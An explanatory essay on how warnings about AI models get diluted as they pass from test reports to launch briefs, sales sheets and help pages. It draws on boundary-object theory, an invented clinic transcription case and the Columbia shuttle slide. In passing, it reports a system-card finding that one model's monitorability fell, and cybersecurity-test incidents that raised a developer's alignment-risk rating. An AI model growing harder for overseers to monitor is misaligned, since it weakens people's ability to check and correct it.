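# How safety warnings get lost when AI documentation serves many audiences

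## What AI documentation is and who reads it

AI documentation is a developer's written record of what an AI model is for, how staff tested it and where it fails. An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from data, such as the language model behind a chatbot or software that turns speech into text. The researchers who test a model usually find its weaknesses first. The people those weaknesses could hurt, such as a patient or a nurse who relies on the output, rarely see the researchers' report. Instead, they see a brochure, a contract or a help page that somebody else wrote for another purpose.

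A warning is a statement that a model fails or is untested under specified conditions, and it is meant to change what someone does. A caveat is a condition or uncertainty attached to a claim, such as the group, setting or test a result applies to. "The model gets 95% of words right" is a claim, and "on adult speakers of American English" is its caveat. A hand-off occurs when one person, team or company passes information or responsibility to the next. At most hand-offs, someone rewrites the warning, usually for good reasons, because the next reader has less time or a different job.

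### The documents and their readers

Eight kinds of document commonly carry a limitation. The table gives the usual arrangement, though small companies merge several of these into one.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | What decision it serves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal test report | Researchers and test engineers | Product managers, safety and compliance staff | Whether to launch, fix or restrict the model |
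| Launch slides | Product managers | Executives | When to release, and with what resources |
| Model card | The model's developers | Engineers and organisations comparing models | Whether the model suits a particular use |
| System card | Research, safety and policy teams at a company building the most capable ("frontier") models | Outside researchers, regulators, journalists, technical customers | Whether to believe the company's safety claims |
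| Sales sheet | Marketing and sales staff | Buyers | Whether to buy |
| Contract | Lawyers for both sides | Lawyers, purchasing staff, possibly a court | Who bears the loss when something goes wrong |
| Acceptable use policy | Lawyers and policy staff | Customers, and the staff who enforce the rules | Which uses to forbid |
| Help page | Support staff and technical writers | People already using the product | How to use it, and what to do when it fails |

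The writers and readers of documentation overlap more than the table suggests. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation schemes and 22 empirical studies of how such schemes work in practice. They divide the people involved into producers and consumers of documentation, but point out that one team can be both. Compliance staff read the engineers' account of a system to check it against the rules, and may then write a document telling the engineers what limits apply. Product managers and designers use technical documents to write the public explanations. So the description of a limitation can be rewritten several times before anyone outside the company reads it.

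Winecoff and Bogen conclude that no single form of documentation serves every reader equally well. A dense technical report suits AI researchers but is too difficult for most other people, and a document that satisfies a compliance requirement may give little practical help to the people deploying the model. Sociologists use the term "boundary object" for something that several groups share and each uses in its own way. Winecoff and Bogen also distinguish documentation from transparency. A company can keep complete internal records and publish few of them.

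Outsiders therefore work from what a company chooses to release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, name users, insurers, investors and policymakers as the people in this position. They argue that public material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They propose a stricter standard for audits by independent experts, under which each finding would state the conditions for its validity and lapse automatically when a key condition stops holding. This would keep the caveats attached to the finding.

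### From two pages to 317

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper written mostly by Google researchers, proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record called a model card. The proposal responded to a series of failures discovered only after models were in use. In the best known case, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could not have learned this from the existing documentation, where there was any.

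The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The section on intended use includes out-of-scope uses, which Mitchell and colleagues modelled on warning labels for food and toys. One of their sample entries rules out using the model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They also asked developers to break results down by group and by condition, since a good average can hide a bad result for some of the people or recordings in it. Many cards that developers have since published have thin or empty sections on limitations.

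The same paper lists seven kinds of reader, which is a lot for a two-page card to serve. They include model developers comparing their results with others', policymakers, and people affected by a model's output, who might use the card to seek a remedy.

Documents for frontier models have since grown much longer than the original form. According to Winecoff and Bogen, the 2023 technical reports for Llama 2 and GPT-4 can exceed 50 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, ends on page 317 in the corrected version of 25 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, ends on page 212. About two thirds of the difference comes from the chapter on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), which shrank from 119 pages to 49.

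Not every developer writes at this length or in this form. OpenAI puts the system card for GPT-6 Astra on a website, so it has no page count to compare. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* is short, which brings it closer to the original idea. It is short partly because it refers readers to the card of an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for the architecture, training data and data processing, so readers need both cards to get all the information.

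Page count is a crude measure of a model card, because a longer card may hold more warnings or just more benchmark charts. The June card has 56 pages on capabilities. But length does change how people read. The June card's executive summary takes up two pages, about the length Mitchell and colleagues had in mind for a whole model card, and many readers probably read only that, so errors in it matter. When Anthropic first published the card, a typing error in the summary gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". The company took 16 days to correct the summary. The error overstated the risk, but the difference between the two ratings is meaningful. In September, Anthropic deliberately raised its assessment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

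Even expert readers read selectively. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these cards at length, focused on what had changed in the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) told readers that nothing meaningful in the training section differed from earlier versions, and moved on. This is a sensible way to read the latest card in a long series, but it means that an old, unfixed limitation gets less attention with every release, even though a first-time customer has never heard of it.

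Shorter documents about the same model accompany each card. The launch post for Fable 5 has a three-sentence paragraph on alignment, in which Anthropic calls the level of misaligned behaviour low and refers readers to a 15-page section of the system card for more detail. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is closer to a sales sheet. It covers performance, coding, cybersecurity, science, data privacy, availability and price, and gives safety and alignment one of its eight headings.

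OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra in three documents of different lengths. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and then gives benchmark scores, including 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics test. In a safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In the full system card, OpenAI disclosed that Astra's monitorability, roughly how easily an overseer can tell what the model is doing, had fallen compared with that predecessor. These statements are compatible, because a model can misbehave less often and still be harder to monitor. But a buyer who reads only the first paragraph of the launch page will get a different impression of Astra than a regulator who reads the system card.

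### Five ways to lose a warning

A warning is lost when it fails to change what the right person does. That can happen in five ways:

- Somebody leaves it out.
- Somebody shortens it until its conditions vanish. "Not for texts under 100 tokens" turns into "works best on longer texts", and nobody can tell any more whether a 90-token message is safe.
- Somebody reclassifies it, which means moving it into a category that carries less urgency, such as from safety defect to customer inconvenience.
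- It goes to the wrong reader, who has no power over the decision or no reason to care.
- The right reader receives it and does not act.

A warning can be lost in the wording, sent to the wrong reader, or ignored by the right one, and each failure requires different evidence. Anyone can spot an omission, a dropped condition or a reclassification by comparing two documents. To show that a warning went to the wrong reader, an investigator also has to know who received each document and who made the decision. Showing that the right reader ignored it requires emails, minutes or testimony, which usually become available only after something has gone badly wrong. Studies that compare published documents will therefore tend to find losses in the wording and miss the other two failures.

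The June system card contains a warning that could easily miss the readers who most need it, outside developers building, say, a companionship app. Anthropic found that some of the new model's responses to users who talk about suicide and self-harm had got worse. According to the summary, the company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, on claude.ai, its own chat website. Companies that build their own apps on the model write their own system prompts, so they cannot assume that the fix comes with the model. Anthropic measured a similar gap for another model, Opus 5, which handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the programming interface with no system prompt. Anthropic published the warning in the summary and again in about three pages that begin on page 77, but this does not ensure that outside developers see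 it.

### One warning in four documents

The following case is invented. A company makes a speech model that turns recorded conversations into text, and it hopes to sell the model to medical clinics. The model sometimes writes down things that nobody said. Its test team cuts recordings into short segments, checks each transcript against the audio, and reports:

> We tested 10,000 segments. In 100 of them (1%) the model produced text that nobody had spoken. Of the 1,000 segments with a long pause, 40 contained invented text (4%). The recordings included no drug doses, so we do not know how the model handles them. Do not use it for prescriptions until we have tested this.

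This is a good warning. The 9,000 segments without a long pause account for the other 60 inventions, a rate of about 0.7%, so a long pause makes an invention six times as likely. The 1% rate therefore holds only for recordings with the same share of pauses as the test set. In a clinic where half of all segments contain a long pause, the expected rate would be 2.3% (half of 4% plus half of 0.7%). The report doesn't describe the inventions, and it counts a stray "thank you" the same as a made-up symptom.

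A product manager then has one line for the model in a brief on the coming launch:

> Known issues: 1% hallucination rate. Accuracy may dip on audio with long pauses. Support for drug doses planned for next quarter.

The brief omits the 4% figure and the link between pauses and invented text. "Accuracy may dip" sounds like misheard words. In the report, the sentence about doses described an untested danger and gave an instruction, but the brief turns it into a feature that will arrive a little late. An executive who reads the brief will ask whether next quarter is realistic, and will have no reason to ask whether clinics might dictate prescriptions in the meantime.

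The sales sheet is shorter still:

> 99% accurate transcription, built for busy clinics.

Pauses and doses are missing. The remaining number is also wrong, because the testers counted only invented text, and a segment with no invented text can still contain many misheard words. "Built for busy clinics" goes further than an omission, since it promotes use in the setting where the testers had asked for restraint.

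Last comes the help page, which a technical writer puts together from the brief:

> Transcripts may contain errors. For best results, speak clearly and avoid long pauses. Always check important details.

Part of the warning reappears as a tip on how to talk. A doctor can follow the tip but cannot stop a frightened patient from falling silent. The word "errors" is also misleading, because people who check a transcript for errors look for words that seem out of place, and an invented sentence can read perfectly well. The page does not distinguish doses from other details. It also reaches the doctor only after the clinic has signed the contract, so even a complete warning would have come too late for the person who decided to buy.

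Now suppose the clinic's purchasing manager asks for the original test report and gets it complete, including the line about prescriptions. The clinic has already announced a start date. The manager writes "noted" on the report and files it, and the doctors begin dictating prescriptions on the first morning.

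## How groups with different expertise share a document

In the invented clinic case, the testers and the purchasing manager used the same report for different purposes. The testers wrote it to keep doctors from dictating prescriptions. The manager needed it to complete a purchase file, and it served that purpose well. The sale went through although nobody had settled what the report required of the clinic. Since the late 1980s, sociologists have studied how people with very different training share documents and other objects, mostly to explain why their cooperation succeeds. Their work also helps explain how a warning can reach everyone involved without having any effect.

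### A zoology museum and its trappers

The founding study, *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989), used letters, field notebooks and university archives to reconstruct the work of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, from 1907 to 1939. Annie Montague Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum and paid for its building, salaries and expeditions. Its first director, the zoologist Joseph Grinnell, wanted to show how changes in the environment drive evolution, so he needed precise records, over decades, of which animals lived where.

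Grinnell depended on people whose goals differed from his. Alexander hoped to preserve a record of Californian wildlife before farms and towns replaced it. Amateur collectors enjoyed camping and outwitting animals, and liked to feel that they were contributing to science. University administrators measured the museum by the money and prestige it brought in. Trappers wanted to be paid, and Alexander complained in a letter to Grinnell that it was nearly impossible to get one to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull and made the specimen less useful.

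These groups never agreed on what the museum was for, and according to Star and Griesemer they didn't need to: "Consensus is not necessary for cooperation". They credit the museum's success to a strict set of collecting methods and a supply of boundary objects, which they define as "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". Such an object is loosely defined when several groups share it, and each group defines it more tightly for its own use.

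Maps of California show how groups with different expertise can share a document. The amateurs' maps looked like road maps and marked campsites, trails and good places to collect. The biologists' maps had the same state outline, but the inside was shaded into "life zones", an ecological classification. Both groups could talk about California, and each could fill in its own map without asking the other's permission.

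Star and Griesemer describe four types of boundary object and add that the list is not exhaustive. The AI parallels below are not theirs.

- **Repositories** are indexed collections, such as a library or the museum itself. People take out what they need without having to negotiate over its purpose. A website that hosts thousands of AI models along with their model cards works in much the same way.
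- **Ideal types** are descriptions too general to fit any single case exactly. The idea of a species is one, since no specimen matches it in every detail. "General-purpose assistant" does a similar job in AI.
- **Coincident boundaries** are objects with the same outline and different contents, like the two maps. A model's name is a fair equivalent. Engineers, lawyers and customers all use it, and each group files different facts under it.
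- **Standardised forms** collect the same items of information from people who work far apart. The museum gave amateurs a form to fill in for every animal they caught. A model card is a form of this kind.

### Why some shared documents do not qualify

The term "boundary object" spread through sociology, medicine, management and computer science, and its meaning became looser. Audiences kept asking Star whether everything was a boundary object. In *This Is Not a Boundary Object* (Star, 2010), she answered by restating the idea in three parts. First, different groups can interpret the object differently. Second, its structure grows out of what those groups need to know and do to work together. Third, people move back and forth between the vague version they share and the specific versions they use within their own groups.

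Most researchers had kept the part about interpretation and dropped the other two. Stoytcheva recounts in *The American flag in context* that Star found it fairly uninteresting to call the American flag a boundary object merely because people see different things in it. She was more interested in people whose work is connected through the flag. Star also warned that the concept is not useful at every scale. A form that links two departments may fit the concept well, but "the AI safety literature" is probably too big and varied.

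By this standard, a model card is a boundary object if, for example, a test engineer and a support writer both rely on it, adapt it for their own tasks, and return to the common version when something changes. Many published cards don't qualify. A developer may post one because the hosting site has a space for it, and nobody works from it afterwards.

Showing a rewritten version to the people behind the original is especially important for warnings. A support writer might turn "4% invented text after long pauses" into "avoid long pauses". Adapting text like this is normal and often helpful, but if the writer shows the tip to the test team, the testers can see that it no longer mentions the danger. In the clinic case, the warning passed from the report to the brief to the help page and no version was sent back, so the people who would have spotted the mistake never saw it.

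*The Emergence of Boundary Spanning Competence in Practice* (Levina and Vaast, 2005), based on field research into companies' information systems, draws a related distinction between designated boundary objects and boundary objects in use. Managers can designate an object as shared by announcing that two departments will use it. It becomes a boundary object in use only when people in both departments find it helpful in their own work and recognise it as something they have in common. A count of published model cards therefore measures designation, and researchers have to watch people at work or ask them to find out about use.

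The museum also had the advantage of a standard structure, which AI developers mostly lack. Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, pointed out that the usual examples of boundary objects, such as forms, maps and school grades, already have a standard structure, and asked how groups without one get started. Developers of frontier models are still close to that starting point, since their cards differ so much in length and form. A buyer comparing several models on invented text, for example, cannot expect to find it under the same heading or measured in the same way in each card.

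### Three boundaries and a warning that fails at each

A reader may fail to act on a warning because the words are unfamiliar, because familiar words mean something else to that reader, or because acting would be against the reader's interests. In *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming*, Carlile (2004) calls the boundary between specialists syntactic when their vocabularies differ, semantic when their meanings differ, and pragmatic when their interests conflict. Carlile developed the scheme to explain innovation in companies, and illustrated it with an engineering tool that teams shared in the early stages of designing a car. It also fits warnings well, and those about the invented speech model from the clinic case can fail at all three boundaries.

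In a **syntactic** failure, the reader doesn't know the writer's code. For example, the test team writes "WER 6.1%, INS 1.4% on LP subset", and a sales representative skips the line because they don't know that WER means word error rate, INS counts words nobody said, and LP stands for long pauses. Carlile's remedy is transfer, which means conveying the information in a code both sides know. Here, that takes a glossary or ten minutes spent writing out the abbreviations. The failure is fairly easy to notice because the representative knows they didn't understand the line.

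A semantic problem occurs when readers know every word of a warning but misunderstand what it means. Suppose the team behind an AI transcription tool writes that "1% of segments contain invented text". A doctor might take this to mean that about one consultation in a hundred will have a problem. But if each segment lasts ten seconds, a ten-minute consultation contains 60 of them. If inventions occur independently, the chance that a consultation contains at least one is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. In practice, they may cluster in bad recordings, which would lower the figure. Someone who understands both the team's work and the doctor's needs to restate the result per consultation.

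Semantic failures are hard to catch because nobody feels confused. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) gives the example of a medical database. A secretary leaves abortion out because they regard it as a crime rather than a medical matter, while another user records it as a routine procedure. A third person then compiles statistics from the database for a court case and cannot see that the entries follow two definitions. If two AI teams each count "harmful outputs" in their own way, their combined total could mix definitions in the same way.

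A **pragmatic** problem arises when groups understand each other but have conflicting interests. The sales manager understands "Do not use it for prescriptions until we have tested this", but the test would take two months, and the manager's bonus depends on signing the clinic this month. Rewording the warning won't help. Somebody with authority over both teams has to decide whether to delay the launch, accept a smaller contract or leave a feature switched off. In practice this means negotiation. Carlile calls the process "transformation" because people have to change what they know and how they work, and sometimes the product changes as well. For example, the developer might make the software leave every dose blank for the doctor to type in.

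In an earlier working paper, Carlile stressed that each more complex boundary requires a more complex process. It is a mistake to use the easiest remedy everywhere, by resending the document or adding another paragraph of explanation. Asking readers to put the warning in their own words and say what they will do about it is one way to find out which kind of problem they have. A reader who misstates the warning needs a glossary or a translation. If a reader states it correctly but plans to go ahead anyway, the obstacle is probably a conflict of interest, which a clearer document is unlikely to remove.

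Groups that work in the same building can also understand the same thing differently. In *Sharing Meaning Across Occupational Communities*, Bechky (2003) studied engineers, technicians and assemblers at a company that made equipment for producing computer chips. She traced their misunderstandings to differences in their language, where they worked and how they thought of the product. The engineers worked mainly with drawings and the assemblers with the machine itself. Creating common ground helped, for instance by going to the machine and pointing at the part in question, which changed how people understood the product.

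The equivalent for the speech model would be to play a doctor ten seconds of silence and then show the sentence the model wrote for it. That would probably explain the problem better than another percentage. But Bechky's engineers could walk to the production floor, while a clinic and a software company may share only the documents.

### What interviews with AI teams have found

*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of the interview studies, covering 45 people in 28 organisations. The researchers held interviews of 30 to 60 minutes about where data scientists, who build models, run into trouble with software engineers, who build the products around them. They deliberately recruited mostly outside the technology giants, so only six of the organisations were big technology companies, compared with eleven mid-size companies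 and five startups. They also compared what they heard with 61 earlier papers and sent a full draft to the interviewees. Ten replied, and all generally agreed with it.

Collaboration was hardest when teams set requirements, negotiated over training data, and fitted the finished model into a product. The organisations divided the work in very different ways. In one, a single team built both the model and the product for a government client, while in another, separate model and product teams met over requirements, data and the software interface. Smaller organisations and newcomers to machine learning struggled more. Nahar and colleagues recommend, among other things, that teams clearly document who is responsible for what at each of these points.

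Nahar and colleagues' account of ordinary software engineering suggests one reason why warnings fail to pass between teams. Engineers usually divide a large program into components and give each an interface, a description of what goes in and what comes out, so that teams can work without knowing each other's details. In practice, they note, interfaces rarely specify everything, and people go looking for what is missing. For a speech-to-text model, "audio in, text out" is complete enough for most purposes, but the fact that long pauses produce invented text remains an internal detail until somebody adds it to the description.

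In *Solving Separation-of-Concerns Problems in Collaborative Design of Human-AI Systems through Leaky Abstractions*, Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) studied how people get around this. They interviewed 21 professionals in 14 organisations, including AI engineers, data scientists, managers and researchers who study how people use products. An abstraction is a simplified description that hides detail, and it leaks when some of the detail shows through, which programmers usually regard as a fault. The interviewees created leaks on purpose by improvising materials that exposed low-level details of the AI to the designers, and of the design to the engineers.

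This is encouraging because people notice when the official description is too thin and do something about it. But improvised material usually stays with the people who were present, so it is less useful to someone who joins the project later or works for a customer.

In *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team*, Piorkowski, Park and colleagues (2021) studied a much smaller group more closely. They held ten sessions with three data scientists and a strategy consultant from one IBM department. The department built AI applications for other IBM teams and then handed them over completely, so its staff had good reason to explain their work well. The participants brought materials they had used to communicate with colleagues in other roles, including slides, documents, code repositories and the README files that introduce those repositories.

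The main difficulty was mismatched expertise, and the AI developers had to close the gap. They held informal teaching sessions and met their colleagues continually, partly to build trust. The slides did not have to include everything because somebody was usually there to explain them, but a person who inherits them a year later won't have that explanation.

The researchers' coding scheme, the list of topics they used to sort the transcripts, has five entries for information that data scientists provided: the project's objective, the choice of algorithm, the model's performance, its improvement on earlier versions, and the validation of its results. It has no separate entry for limitations. Staff may well have raised weaknesses under performance or validation, and the study had four participants, so this is weak evidence. Still, a team that reports under these headings could easily give a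 full account of its work without warning against any particular use.

*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) gives the best example of people moving back and forth in the way Star described. It is a case study of software that helps pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue samples, to grade prostate cancer. The team wrote training materials for pathologists to read before they used the assistant. Writing them changed the team's understanding of what users needed, which led the team to change how it developed and assessed the model. In an earlier study, *"Hello AI"* (2019), the same researchers interviewed 21 pathologists, who wanted to know the assistant's strengths and limitations before they started using it.

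Here, writing the user documentation early exposed gaps in the testing. Most companies write help pages last, when it is too late to change anything. This is one case, reported by the team that did the work, but the approach is easy to copy. A developer could draft the help page before the final round of tests and see which of a doctor's obvious questions nobody can answer.

In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built for sharing technical plans across roles. They first worked with eight practitioners to understand why such plans so rarely reach non-technical colleagues in a usable form. In their prototype, technical staff lay out a development plan as visual blocks. Colleagues in other roles then review the blocks for possible harms, using checklists and users simulated by a language model. In a test with 18 practitioners, people identified more potential harms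 with the tool than with ordinary worksheets. Interactive model cards apply a similar idea to finished models.

The AI LEGO study has an advantage over the interview studies because it includes a comparison. But it measured how many harms people could name at the design stage. It did not measure whether anyone would have changed the product as a result, which is the harder question if the obstacle is a conflict of interest.

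This research is good evidence that the problem exists, but weak evidence of how large it is. None of these studies followed a single warning from the tester who found it to the customer who needed it. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed few managers and no clients, and Piorkowski and colleagues heard only from AI developers. The studies include almost no sales staff or purchasing managers, who handled the warning in the clinic case when it was most easily lost. The interviews by Nahar, Piorkowski and Subramonyam also date from 2022 or earlier, when a team would typically train a model itself for a particular product. Staff at a company that rents a general-purpose model today do not work alongside the people who tested it.

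### When flexible meaning is dangerous

Boundary objects let people cooperate without agreeing, which is a serious problem if this theory is used as a guide to writing warnings. No harm is done if an amateur sees a museum's squirrel skin as a souvenir of a good camping trip and Grinnell sees it as evidence about evolution. But a warning is meant to make the reader do something in particular. If the testers read a sentence as a ban and the product manager reads it as an item for next quarter, the warning has already failed, and their smooth cooperation makes the failure harder to see. At General Motors, staff for years treated a deadly ignition-switch defect as a matter of customer convenience.

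Star and Griesemer's own descriptions support the objection. They write that ideal types delete "local contingencies" and that standardised forms delete "local uncertainties". They mention the deletion of uncertainties as an advantage, which it is for someone comparing thousands of specimens. But a caveat about long pauses is a local contingency, and "we have not tested drug doses" is a local uncertainty, so these warnings can be deleted too.

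Star's later essay gives a sad example of what a form can leave out. In nineteenth-century England, doctors who studied epilepsy asked patients' families to record seizures on printed sheets with checklists for symptoms and times. The families, who were poor and desperate to help, filled in the sheets in pencil and used the margins for what the form had no room for: the patient had eaten soup that was too hot, been out in the night air, or ridden alone in a carriage. Star found that the doctors dismissed these notes as unimportant, and they disappeared into the files.

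Some of the notes were probably medically worthless, but the doctors could not have found out which ones, because they had decided what counted as information when they designed the form. Similarly, if a model card has fields for accuracy, training data and intended use, and a tester finds an odd result that fits none of them, the result ends up in a margin or a chat message.

People can share an object by holding part of it fixed and leaving the rest flexible. The museum that Star and Griesemer studied did this, though later writers tend to forget that half of their explanation. Grinnell required collectors to record the exact place of capture, including the altitude and county, and to number everything from one expedition in a single series. They also had to take thorough notes, including details that seemed unimportant at the time, since nobody could predict what later researchers would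 need. Star and Griesemer quote a zoologist friend who said that without a label "a specimen is just dead meat". Similarly, a percentage in AI documentation is of little use without its test conditions.

The collecting rules covered only method. Amateurs could join an expedition for the scenery and hold any opinion about evolution, or none, as long as they labeled specimens correctly. A developer could standardize warnings the same way, by requiring each one to state the conditions under which the model fails, how often it failed in each test, what remains untested, and what the reader must not do. Readers could still care about the warning for different reasons. A lawyer may be thinking of a lawsuit and a nurse of a patient, and that does no harm if both know that the model must not be used to take down prescriptions.

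Somebody has to choose what stays fixed, though. Huvila (2011), in *The Politics of Boundary Objects*, used the case of archaeological reports to argue that making a boundary object is always partly an exercise of power. The sales team will want a say in any sentence it is forbidden to change. Star and Griesemer warn that protocols are sure to fail if they simply impose one group's view on the others. Grinnell kept the rules simple enough for people with no training in biology, and light enough that collecting stayed fun.

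Grinnell also had leverage that AI test teams usually lack, because specimens came to him as the expert. Collectors who wanted money or scientific recognition had to meet the museum's standards, and a carelessly labelled skin was worth less to them. Warnings about AI pass from the experts to people who know less about the model, so the testers have no natural opportunity to reject a bad copy. By the time their findings have become "99% accurate transcription" on a sales sheet, the sheet is on its way to a customer.

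The comparison has another weakness. Star and Griesemer admit that they tell the story mainly from the point of view of the director and the patron, whose papers the university kept. The trappers left far fewer records, so the museum's methods may have worked less smoothly than the archives suggest.

A company could give its testers something like Grinnell's position by requiring their signature on every document that uses their results. That would have stopped the sales sheet, and probably the help page. It would not have affected the purchasing manager, who had the full report, including its conditions, and had to meet a start date.

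## How summaries drop caveats

The clinic's purchasing manager had the full test report, but most people who make decisions about a model work from a summary, such as a launch brief, the opening pages of a system card or a few paragraphs from a chatbot. A summary has to leave things out, and caveats are easy to cut because the main result still makes sense without them.

James March and Herbert Simon called this process uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958), a founding text in the study of how companies and agencies work. Someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The summary usually contains a finding, a headline number and perhaps a recommendation. It leaves out the sample size, the test conditions, the assumptions, any colleague's objections and any mention of tests that nobody ran. March and Simon did not treat this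 as a fault, since no executive could run a company from raw data. But it gives the summariser a lot of influence, because readers can't easily check the conclusion and have to decide how far to trust the person who reached it.

The next reader can't recover the uncertainty from the summary, because very different evidence can produce the same sentence. In the clinic case, the testers found invented text in 100 of 10,000 segments. If those segments were a random sample, the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. Finding invented text in 1 of 100 segments would also give "1%", but the true rate could then be anywhere from almost zero to over 5%. A product manager who sees only "1%" can't tell which test was run and has no particular reason to ask.

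### What the engineers knew about the foam

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) follows one case of uncertainty absorption almost hour by hour. A piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day. Columbia stayed in orbit for 16 days and broke apart on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

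The Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers from NASA and its contractors, had to estimate the damage without a clear picture of the wing. A Boeing engineer used Crater, a model that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Engineers had previously checked Crater against projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, fired at single tiles. The team estimated this piece of foam at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that size. The board later put it at about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times. Nobody had tested anything so large because nobody believed that debris that size could hit the shuttle.

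Within the tested range, Crater tended to predict more damage than occurred, so engineers called it "conservative". For the foam strike, it predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated damage in the small-projectile tests and did not account for the tile's tougher bottom layer. The second reason was reasonable, but the first assumed that Crater would also overestimate damage from an object hundreds of times larger, which no test had shown. The engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it in this case.

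The hole that destroyed Columbia was in one of the reinforced carbon panels along the wing's front edge, and the evidence on these panels was weaker still. The team assessed them with a formula that engineers had calibrated with ice in 1984. It indicated that debris would get through at impact angles above 15 degrees, and in one of the team's scenarios the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that foam would not penetrate because it is less dense than ice, though some were uncomfortable with this argument. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, nobody fully presented the assumptions behind it to the managers.

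### The slide and the three-minute summary

The team presented its findings on 24 January to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room during the flight. One slide on the Crater test data was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A manager could easily read that title as good news about the tiles.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed a copy of the slide with comments by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information. Tufte pointed out that "conservatism" referred to the choice of test model, not the predicted damage. The slide had 11 simple sentences at six levels of importance. The crucial fact came at the bottom: "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database", followed by the two volumes, 1,920 cubic inches against 3. "Significant" and "significantly" appeared five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable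 effect in a barely relevant test to damage that would kill everyone on board. Tufte proposed changing the slide's title to "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

The slide included the caveat, and anyone could have divided 1,920 by 3. But a reader had to reach the last line and then give it more weight than the title.

The engineers also stressed the uncertainties aloud, but they concluded that their analysis did not show a "safety-of-flight issue", NASA's term for a danger to the shuttle and its crew. Engineers who attended believed that management focused on this conclusion and paid little attention to how uncertain it was.

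At 8 a.m. McCormack summarised the briefing for the Mission Management Team, which Linda Ham chaired. The engineers had taken 40 minutes. McCormack took about three and did not show their charts. He called Crater the engineers' "official evaluation tool" and did not mention how far the foam lay outside its test data. He did say there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it hit and at what angle. He then told Ham they saw no safety-of-flight issue "yet in anything that we've looked at". Within seconds, Ham restated this as "no safety of flight, no issue for this mission", dropping "yet" and "in anything that we've looked at".

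Ham also confirmed with McCormack that the damage would be "a turnaround issue only", meaning repair work before the shuttle's next flight. A log entry just before 9 a.m. recorded that there appeared to be no safety-of-flight issue. The official minutes omitted the foam strike, so anyone relying on them to follow the mission wouldn't have learned about it.

One engineer did try to put a caveat back. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, emailed McCormack and others on 26 January to say that Ham had probably come away thinking the analysis was finished, when one case had still been open. McCormack told Ham the next day that the work had continued and had reached the same conclusion. This corrected the record on whether the analysis had been complete, but McCormack did not tell her how little test data supported it.

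### How much the slide mattered

NASA officials kept giving the Columbia Accident Investigation Board slides in place of technical reports, and the board saw this as a sign of poor technical communication across the agency. In *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, a web post about the slide, Tufte (2003) concluded that serious analysis requires serious tools.

The dates support the objection that managers had made up their minds before they could have seen the slide. On 17 January, before any analysis had begun, shuttle managers said they believed the strike posed no safety problem. On 21 January Ham said there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight, and asked whether NASA's reasons for flying after earlier foam losses had been sound. If they weren't, the next launch might be delayed. On 22 January managers turned down a request for military images of the wing. On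 23 January a flight director emailed the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". The engineers presented their slide on the morning of 24 January.

Managers were also under pressure to keep to a schedule. NASA headquarters wanted to launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004 and sent employees a screensaver counting down to that date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It criticised managers for making the engineers prove that Columbia was in danger, when an organisation that takes safety seriously would have demanded proof that it was safe. The engineers couldn't get the images they needed to prove anything, because managers wanted proof first. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who wrote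 most of the board's chapter on history, called the lack of communication between NASA's layers "structural secrecy".

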